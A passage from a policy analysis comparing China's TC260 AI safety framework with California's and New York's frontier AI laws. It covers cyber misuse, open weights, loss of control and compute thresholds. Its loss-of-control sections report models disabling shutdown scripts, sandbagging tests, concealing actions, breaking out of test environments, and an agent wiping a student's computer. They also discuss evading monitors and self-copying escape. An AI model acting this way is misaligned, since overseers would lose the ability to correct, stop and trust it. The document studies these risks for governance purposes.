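| A criminal directs each step of an attack and uses a model for expert advice | Spreading attack capability | Probably outside the definition |
| A criminal gives an agent a target and leaves it to work alone | Spreading attack capability | Unsupervised cyberattack |
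| An agent with a lawful task breaks into another company's systems | Attack begun by an agent | Unsupervised cyberattack |
| A model writes a virus, which then spreads without the model | Spreading attack capability | Probably outside the definition |

The last case is outside the definition because the virus, not the frontier model, carries out the attack. A developer could argue that the second case is outside it too if the criminal checked the agent's progress every hour, since that might count as meaningful supervision. The wording seems to imply that closer supervision by a criminal can take an attack out of the definition, which would be a strange result.

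A broader clause covering expert-level help with hacking might have included a great deal of ordinary security work, because code that tests a network's defences can also be used to attack them. But the narrow clause seems to leave out a very plausible route to a large disaster in the near future, in which a team of skilled criminals uses AI to work faster.

Companies' own policies can fill part of this gap. The *safety security framework* quoted above covers models that enable attacks normally requiring well-resourced human experts, and has no condition about supervision. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to set out a "kill chain", the steps an attacker must complete. For ransomware, these might be getting into a network, gaining administrator privileges, spreading to other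 machines and encrypting the files. A developer can then test which steps a model can perform and set its threshold accordingly. For example, the developer might accept a model that writes convincing phishing emails but add safeguards once a model can complete the whole chain.

### A worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot excluded cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

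The exclusion doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model. The score rose by 48 percentage points, when it would have risen by 57.5 without the exclusion. Someone who moved from the old model to the new one would still have a far better hacking tool, despite Moonshot's precaution.

This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming ability. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the skill needed to exploit it, and Moonshot could hardly remove programming from the training data. An agent can also try an attack on a test machine, see at once whether it worked, and try again. Excluding data may work better for biological weapons, because they depend more on specialized knowledge and each laboratory experiment takes time. We therefore cannot judge from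 the Kimi result how well TC260's advice on weapons data would work.

Moonshot's decision resembles that advice, but this is not evidence that the Framework prompted it. Version 1.0 did not list cyberattack among the fields whose data developers should exclude, and companies have their own reasons to avoid being blamed for an attack.

The example also shows that the effect of excluding cyberattack material depends on where a developer sets its capability threshold. Suppose Moonshot had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on this test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed them with or without the material. If the threshold had been 85%, the exclusion would have brought the model's score below it, and Moonshot would not have had to add the safeguards. A developer could publish either threshold in its frontier AI framework, since the state acts do not prescribe a level.

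Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). After that, anyone with enough computing power could try to restore the missing material by fine-tuning. For an open model, it would be more useful to measure the score after someone had tried hard to do this, or with a search tool that could find hacking manuals.

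### Misuse of open-weight models

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260's main warning about open models was that flaws in a foundation model could pass into products that other companies built on it. By version 3.0, TC260 was also concerned about people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards. The new version specifies what users must not do when downloading and using open-source models, according to the presenter in the CCTV News interview with Wen Yuheng. Wen said that precautions should become stricter as the risk rises, and that this need not hold back innovation.

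Honest companies may follow rules for users, but a terrorist group will not, and the Framework is voluntary. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. The decision to release is therefore the last point at which a developer or a regulator can reliably prevent misuse.

China has not used that point to stop open releases. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for ensuring that AI stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Concordia AI judged that new Chinese export controls on AI that autumn did not mean the end of open weights.

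The state acts address this issue through the developer's risk assessment. Releasing a model's weights counts as deployment, so a large developer would seem to have to consider what people could foreseeably do with them, including removing the safeguards. It could not rely on refusals that a user can quickly train away.

Defenders of open models reply that security teams need them too. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have promoted open weights partly because such teams can inspect and adapt the models for defensive work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself during the 2026 breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack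 can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Papadatos has the better argument where defenders are slow to act, as hospitals often are. But the Hugging Face case shows that some defenders do benefit, and they would bear some of the harm from data exclusion. A model that is worse at helping criminals find flaws is probably also worse at helping engineers find the flaws they want to repair. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise in which developers open their models in stages, according to how much safety they have demonstrated. Under this scheme, Moonshot might have given security teams the full version of Kimi K3.1 Pro through a controlled service and released only the filtered weights to everyone else.

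## Loss of human control over AI

Loss of control is the danger that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from criminal misuse, in which the model does what somebody wants. California's and New York's acts both use the term without defining it. TC260 has written about the danger in every version of the Framework, but the Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), covers several problems that need different remedies.

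### Escape, overreach and the spread of knowledge

Humans lose control of an AI system when the people responsible for it cannot stop it or change what it does. For example, a model might copy itself to computers its developer does not know about, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies.

Overreach, where an agent exceeds its permissions but its operator can still stop it, is more common. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports a case that Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described at a Chinese computing conference that year. One of Xu's students told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead, and all the data there was lost. The student could presumably have switched the agent off, but too late to save the data.

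TC260 also used the term "loss of control" in version 2.0's warning about weapons knowledge. There it refers to a failure of the controls that keep such knowledge away from terrorists, which could happen even if the AI obeyed its users perfectly. Switching off the model would not remove what the terrorists had already learned. Because this is a problem of misuse, a count of Chinese references to loss of control over AI should exclude it.

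Escape and overreach are harder to distinguish, because overreach can lead to escape. An agent that gives itself extra permissions to finish a task faster has overreached. If it uses those permissions to disable the program that monitors it, its operator may soon be unable to stop it.

### How researchers define the term

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, tried to define the Chinese term for "loss of control" in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS). Li found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. Li proposed that an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it.

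The "or" makes this definition very broad. A translation program that garbles a contract has failed to do what people intended, so it would count as out of control even though anyone can close it. The part about oversight and intervention is closer to what most people mean by loss of control.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide how far a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group with money, training or equipment and also helps organize or plan its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. Suppose a company sets up an AI purchasing agent, gives it a budget and reviews its work every week. The company has overall control of the agent, but it lacks effective control of each purchase because it doesn't order them individually. If human control of AI meant effective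 control, almost every useful agent would already be out of control. A rule that AI must always stay under human control therefore has to mean something looser, and TC260's principle on human control does not specify how much looser.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, started from scenarios instead. They work at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception and related behaviour. From 130 earlier works they extracted 12 concrete scenarios, which they compared by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Apollo Research distinguishes three degrees:

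- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but too little to count as a national-level event in US government risk assessments;
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The student's lost data would rank as a deviation. Most disasters large enough to fall under the state acts would probably rank as at least bounded, although one that ended within minutes would score low on persistence. The scale is less useful for near misses because it ranks events largely by the harm they do. If a model broke out of its test environment and engineers caught it before it did any damage, the event might rank as a deviation or not at all, yet it would worry the engineers far more than a garbled contract.

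*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which deals with AI that companies use on their own code and systems, offers a definition that suits such cases better. Under this definition, people lose control when they can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes an AI makes within the time they have to prevent serious harm. The time limit is a valuable addition because engineers who need two days to undo a change have not kept control if the damage takes two hours.

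### From a future scenario to observed behaviour

In version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 covered the danger of an uncontrollable AI in a single sentence, warning that AI might in future acquire outside resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". TC260 classed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children.

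The framework's technical countermeasure for this risk was weak. It called for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and similar sectors to have efficient "emergency management and control measures". Such measures could help a ministry whose software had failed, but they would do little against an AI that replicates itself and seeks power. TC260 gave more practical advice to users in those sectors, telling them to keep AI under human authorization and control and to be able to switch quickly to people or traditional methods after an accident.

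Version 2.0 expanded the scenario to include a sudden and unexpected "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources and compete with people for control. The new principle on preventing loss of control referred to risks that could threaten humanity's survival and development. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

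The practical content was in the appendix on trustworthy AI, where TC260 put human control first in its list of principles, as Sheehan and Singer report. TC260 said developers and operators should build human control into the critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker presumably halts a system automatically when its behaviour crosses a set limit, while one-click control would let a person stop the system with a single command. TC260 also wanted developers to test their models regularly for the risk of loss of control.

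The rule on final decisions is hard to follow when an agent makes decisions faster than people can review them. If an agent approves ten thousand refunds an hour, nobody can review them all, and a manager who signs them off unread is not really making the decision. Limiting the rule to critical stages helps, but someone still has to decide which stages are critical. For example, a bank might reasonably require approval for any payment above a certain sum and for any change to the agent's own permissions.

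A model may be able to disable its own circuit breaker. In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports that some models told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. A circuit breaker therefore has to be somewhere the model cannot reach. It also could not stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model, a limitation shared by the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. California dropped that requirement, so the voluntary Chinese text recommended more on emergency stops than the state's binding act requires.

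In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 rewrote the principle on loss of control. It now begins with "prominent risks" such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A different principle, on ensuring safety, mentions human survival.

TC260 also lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the risks of models themselves. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" gives examples. Besides the models that resisted shutdown, some recognized they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others exploited flaws in a test environment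 to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to operate AI, interrupt it and rely on safety tests. This is a large change from 2024, when TC260 treated an AI acquiring outside resources by itself as a future ethical problem. By 2026 it described the same conduct as a technical fault in existing models and gave examples. It still treats an AI breaking away completely from human control as a possible derivative risk, one of the wider effects of AI on society.

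### Agents that overstep their permissions

In a May 2026 policy document, Chinese regulators defined agents as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (Sinocism's translation). Each capability gives an agent another way to go wrong, and version 3.0 of the Framework groups the risks similarly.

TC260 also warns of faulty planning, in which an agent misunderstands what its user wants or an attacker replaces its goal. Attackers may tamper with the tools an agent uses or with the results those tools return. They may also corrupt or steal the agent's memory. An agent with a false bank account number in its memory, for instance, could send payments to that account for months.

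Many of these failures begin with an attacker or a careless operator and do not require the agent to have any aim of its own. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, told the conference where Xu spoke that agents are clever but childish and very easily misled. Wei added that people instruct agents mainly in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to set exact limits. An instruction to "clean up the server" might mean deleting temporary files or everything that nobody has opened this year.

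TC260 calls version 3.0's appendix on agents a risk management framework. It fills nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on risk grading and two for the one on trustworthy AI. These lengths suggest that the drafters now see agents as something to manage in detail, but still treat trustworthy AI as a matter of basic principles.

To limit overreach, Apollo Research recommends that organizations consider where they use a system, which actions its tools make possible, and what the system has permission to do. A scheduling agent, for example, needs to read a calendar but not delete emails. This approach does not require knowing what a model is capable of or inclined to do, and it fits with TC260's concern about excessive permissions. However, Apollo Research warns that more advanced systems might manipulate users into granting extra permissions or exploit security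 flaws to widen their access. Limits on permissions would then slow an escape but not rule it out.

### Evading control under the state acts

California's and New York's laws cover escape mainly in the last of the three kinds of model behavior listed in their definition of catastrophic risk, a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Neither law defines "evading" or "control". Unsupervised conduct, another of the three, counts only if it is a cyberattack or a crime, but evading control has no such requirement. If a model evades control and the same incident causes enough death or damage, the definition applies regardless of the kind of harm.

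This can change the result in the earlier railway crash example. If a controller orders the model to stop the trains and the model bypasses the order, it has evaded its user's control, and the risk of the same crash could be a catastrophic risk.

By contrast, the route for unsupervised conduct can apply even when nobody has lost control in the ordinary sense. The table shows how the two routes apply to some cases, assuming the harm in each is large enough.

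| Case | Unsupervised attack or crime | Evading control |
|---|---|---|
| An owner tells an agent to steal, then stops watching it | Yes | Probably not |
| A signalling model gets around an order to stop the trains | Probably not | Yes |
| A bookkeeping agent robs a bank and blocks attempts to stop it | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and direct each step of a fraud | No | Probably not |

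The developer in the last case has lost control of its model, but only because people stole it. The owner's case is more debatable. Most developers forbid using their models for theft, so the attorney general might argue that a model that steals on a user's orders has evaded its developer's control. The more natural reading is that the model itself must get around the people trying to control it.

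Another difficulty is that murder normally requires a certain state of mind. The acts cover conduct by a model that would be murder if a human had committed it, but they do not specify what intention a court should imagine for that human. If a model cuts the power to a hospital while pursuing some other goal, the classification could depend on whether the model predicted the deaths. If the model had ignored its operators, a developer might avoid the argument by treating the case as one of evading control.

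A model can also evade control before its developer releases it. California law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. New York's amended act contains a similar duty on internal use, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide to the amendment by the law firm DWT.

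Internal use deserves attention because a company's staff may give a model access that no customer would get. A model that helps maintain the company's software might be able to change its own monitoring tools. If a law applied only once a model was released, the developer could use such a model internally for months without assessing the danger.

Before New York's lawmakers copied California's definition, the State Senate text of their bill as introduced already required developers to describe how their tests assessed whether a model could evade control.

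### A model that deceives its testers but harms nobody

Suppose a model recognizes a safety test and deliberately gives poor answers about biology, so that its developer underestimates what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging. The developer discovers it a week later, and nobody has been harmed.

In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 lists AI deceiving testers and AI hiding its real abilities as risks, whether or not damage follows.

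California's and New York's acts cover a model's deception of its testers less directly. Deception is not one of the three routes to catastrophe in the definition of catastrophic risk, and a poor answer in a test does not itself cause deaths. But the definition concerns the risk of a future disaster, and deception is evidence about that risk. The company can no longer trust the test it used to judge the model safe to release, and a model that misleads its testers may also be more likely to evade its operators. A large developer that has promised in its frontier AI framework to measure dangerous capabilities would have to explain how it can still do so.

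The two states also count some deception by an AI model as a critical safety incident if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, as the New York State Senate's text of the amended act shows. The deception need not injure anyone, whereas a "loss of control" incident must cause death or bodily injury. Lawmakers seem to have seen such deception as a warning sign worth catching early.

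The main difference is that TC260 is concerned with the behaviour itself, while the states are concerned with what it implies about catastrophic risk. Version 3.0's description would fit even a model that cheated on a poetry-writing test. Under the state acts, the developer could reasonably conclude that this cheating had no bearing on catastrophic risk, unless it suggested that the model would also cheat on safety tests.

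### A model that speeds up its own development

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster or better. This matters for human control because each new model may differ from the one that people tested. If development takes two weeks and a thorough safety assessment takes six, assessors will always be describing an old model. They may also come to rely on AI for the assessments.

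In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can predict and control (English version, quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). But neither the preface nor the principles that follow it set a point at which a developer should slow down, test again or tell the authorities.

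Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many people in the West underestimate China's progress on recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it. If Qian is right, the preface is relevant to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones.

SB 53 does not mention self-improvement, but a large developer that uses a frontier model to design the next one is using it internally, and so must assess any resulting catastrophic risk. The model might, for example, plant a hidden flaw that helps its successor evade monitoring. The law does not count faster progress as a catastrophic risk in itself. A company that expected its model to double the pace of research would have to discuss the speedup only if it thought this could lead to catastrophe by one of the routes the law lists.

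The version of New York's act that the legislature first passed came closer to addressing loss of control. The New York State Senate's text of that version required developers to test whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. The list of topics for frontier AI frameworks in California's act has no such item, and neither does DWT's account of the amended New York act. Its absence seems a real loss, because a specific question would have required every large developer to address the possibility, whereas a general duty to assess internal use lets a company decide that the possibility is not worth discussing.

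A speaker at the Chinese computing conference proposed a more definite rule. AI could improve itself, plan, and use resources and tools, but it could not approve its own evolution, rewrite its ultimate goals, expand its resources, or widen its own permissions. This rule would put a human decision between each model and its successor. Its effectiveness would still depend on whether the people who approved the change understood it and had enough time to refuse. Companies need not follow the proposal.

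### Whether the Chinese wording is mainly rhetorical

A sceptic could dismiss much of the Chinese wording as political language that does not tell engineers what to build. President Xi Jinping told a conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times reported, and TC260 uses almost the same phrase in its principle. Sheehan and Singer described official Chinese talk about safety as having been mostly symbolic, and judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice.

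Some of the wording also seems intended for foreign readers. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said that version 2.0 responded to international concepts such as trustworthy AI, according to China Daily. Thorbecke considers the English text of version 3.0 clearly aimed at Western audiences, though such a text can also guide Chinese companies.

The increasing technical detail is better evidence that the framework is meant to do more than reassure people. In two years TC260 went from a single sentence on loss of control to descriptions of specific failures and a long appendix on managing agents. It would have little need to distinguish a corrupted memory from a compromised tool if it only wanted to reassure people. Regulators have also begun to use similar ideas elsewhere. In their May 2026 guidelines on agents, they ask developers to get better at detecting,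 blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and leave the final decision with users.

Real incidents probably explain part of the change. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University who attended meetings at the United Nations in September 2026, told CCTV News that demands for human control had become more specific that year. Experts could now study actual cases of risks they had previously discussed mainly as hypothetical scenarios.

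TC260's detailed advice is of limited use if nobody can check whether companies follow it, and China's capacity for testing appears to lag behind the advice. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write version 3.0, told CCTV News that assessment would combine companies' own evaluations, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, another contributor, said in the same report that China still lacked routine professional testing of safety guardrails.

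The charge of rhetoric is fairly persuasive for escape but much less so for overreach. Most of the detail that TC260 has added concerns agents that misuse permissions, misread instructions or cheat on tests, and engineers can work on all of these problems now. For an AI that competes with people for control, version 2.0 offers a scenario, a principle and an emergency stop, but does not specify what should trigger the stop. The American texts are not much more specific about escape. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers evasion of control in nine words, and the law leaves companies to work out how to test for it.

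## Which developers and models are covered

Very few companies have duties under California's or New York's act. The duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A company is a large frontier developer, with many more duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. TC260's Framework has no such conditions and offers advice to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI.

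### The compute and revenue thresholds

The table lists the duties that apply at each threshold, based on the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
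| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | New York only |

According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold when California's act passed, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The analysts expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. New York may provide the first official list of large developers. Its new office, which must publish the names of companies that file, had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to *New York Attorney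 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A company can become a frontier developer before its model is finished, because the definition includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power. The acts' revenue test for large developers uses the previous calendar year, so a startup with no sales in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

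California's lawmakers added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, then raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no customers could therefore train the most capable model in the world and have only the basic duties. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

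### What counts toward the compute total

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) or other material modification by the developer. A company that spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving computation to later stages.

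The rule is harder to apply when two companies work on the same model. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools, built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. If a Chinese company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train an open model and an American company uses another 5 × 10^25 to adapt it, the total for the adapted model is 1.1 × 10^26, so it appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and neither company has. On this reading, there could be a frontier model for which nobody has duties.

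### Working out a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute used in the original run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 10^12 parameters therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 operations per token and reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

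Many leading Chinese models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. The formula then uses only the active parameters, those that work on a given token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

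This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and three later Chinese models, and by the same calculation all four are far below 10^26.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0% |
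| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8% |

The leading models of 2026 are larger. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Training it on 36 trillion tokens, the highest figure in the table, would take about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. Moonshot would then have had to use more than three times as much compute on later training as on the original run to reach the threshold. K3 is therefore probably not a frontier model under the state acts, but this is less certain than for the earlier models.

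DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports, so it would need about 340 trillion tokens.

Using a model's total size in the formula can give the wrong answer. Counting all 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters would incorrectly put it over the threshold after only 6 trillion training tokens.

### New York's territorial limit and academic exemption

New York's amended act covers a frontier model only if it is at least partly developed, deployed or operated in the state, according to the New York State Senate's text. This probably excludes few commercial models, because a developer that offers its model across the United States will have customers in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that the limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional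 doctrine that restricts how far states can burden interstate trade. California's act has no such limit, so it may apply outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York also exempts the Empire AI research consortium, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The exemption would probably not cover a university's sale of access to a frontier model. California has no academic exemption.

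The difference may not matter much yet, because few universities could afford to train a frontier model. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 cost an estimated $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million.

### Whether the state laws cover Chinese developers

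Neither act exempts foreign companies. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, would easily pass the revenue test because its income from online shopping also counts. Moonshot's annualized revenue was only about $200 million in April 2026. An investor's revenue would count toward Moonshot's total only if the investor controlled it or the two were under common control.

Some Chinese models also have clear connections to the United States. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service. Fortune reported that in mid-July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese. If someone in Manhattan downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a local server, the model would seem to be "operating" in New York, even if its developer has no office or customers there.

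Chinese developers therefore probably fall outside the acts mainly because of the compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar American models.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that, at its release, Moonshot's K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the GDPval-AA v2 benchmark and second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests how well agents do knowledge work. These rankings are weak evidence of whether K3 could help someone build a weapon. If K3 is below the compute threshold, neither California nor New York requires Moonshot to publish an assessment of that risk.

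American companies that use a Chinese model would not take on its developer's duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both acts impose obligations only on model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors. Airbnb, for example, would have no duty to assess whether Qwen posed a catastrophic risk.

### Cheaper training and distillation

Training methods improve, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that the efficiency of training algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could get the result of a 10^26 run with an eighth of the compute. The threshold would then miss some new models that are more powerful than older ones it covers.

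*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, reports that the base models of V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro performed about equally well in DeepSeek's own tests, although V4.1-Flash activates at most 16 billion parameters for each token and V4-Pro activates 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on the same number of tokens, the newer V4.1-Flash needed a third of the compute or less.

Chinese companies have a particular reason to use compute efficiently because they have less of it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A compute threshold is therefore especially likely to underestimate the capabilities of Chinese companies' models.

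As compute gets cheaper, however, more developers can afford 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the act could come to cover many more of them. Newcomers below the revenue threshold would have only the basic duties.

A company could train a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then use 10^25 to distill it, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. The smaller model may keep much of the larger one's ability, but on its own it is well below the threshold. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the larger model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report when it released the smaller one. If a different company did the distilling, that company might have no duties at all. MultiState notes that New York's original act expressly covered distilled models and that the final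 version leaves them out.

One reasonable argument for leaving out distilled models is that developers make many small ones for phones and simple office tasks, and reports on all of them would be of little use. But lawmakers could have covered only those that kept a dangerous ability of the original model, such as expert-level help with pathogens.

### The Framework's wider coverage and the planned grading standard

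The Framework has no compute or revenue threshold, so TC260's advice applies regardless of K3's efficiency. If a Chinese hospital bought a diagnostic system that runs on K3, the Framework would have advice for Moonshot, the company that built the system and the doctors who use it. If a New York hospital bought the same system, only Moonshot could have duties under the RAISE Act, and only if K3 were a frontier model.

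TC260 separates serious risks from minor ones by grading them on use, level of intelligence and scale, rather than by setting a threshold. A free, open model with a hundred million users may earn its developer nothing, so it could be large in scale under TC260's grading while its developer remains far below the states' revenue threshold.

TC260 has been planning a national standard to make grading more precise, called *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. After version 2.0 of the framework came out in September 2025, the committee was still inviting experts to help develop the standard, according to SESEC, so companies did not yet have a finished one to follow.

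The title suggests that the standard will grade applications rather than models or developers. If so, Moonshot could not obtain one grade for K3 that covered every customer. A hospital and a toy manufacturer using K3 would each need their own grade. Much of the work would fall on companies that know their product well but have never tested a model for dangerous abilities. A recommended standard would be voluntary unless another rule made it compulsory.

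### Choosing a test

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training begins, which leaves time to plan tests and security before a dangerous model exists. Outsiders can also check the compute total if a company publishes its model's size and the amount of training data, as several Chinese developers do. This is harder for closed models whose developers keep these figures secret.

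The main objection to compute thresholds is that they measure the resources used to train a model rather than what it can do. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) supports the use of thresholds but warns that more efficient training and distillation can make them obsolete. According to Brookings, critics also worry about a "regulatory cliff". A company could, for instance, stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the rules. A leading laboratory would be unlikely to weaken its best model to avoid publishing some documents, but a company with a less ambitious model might stay below the threshold for that reason.

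A revenue test protects small companies and is easy to check from a firm's accounts, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a developer's models are. New York lawmakers originally proposed covering developers that spent more than $100 million on compute. That test would have covered a well-funded startup with no customers, but it would have been worse at catching efficient developers, since the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 cost only about $5.6 million.

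A test based on use can identify a small model deployed where failure would be dangerous, such as in the railway signalling system from the earlier example, which a test based on compute or revenue would miss. It is much less helpful against deliberate misuse, because a terrorist will not disclose that they intend to use a model to make a pathogen, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies. For weapons risks, a state needs a test that applies to the developer before release. Compute seems the most practical one available, provided that lawmakers revise the test often.

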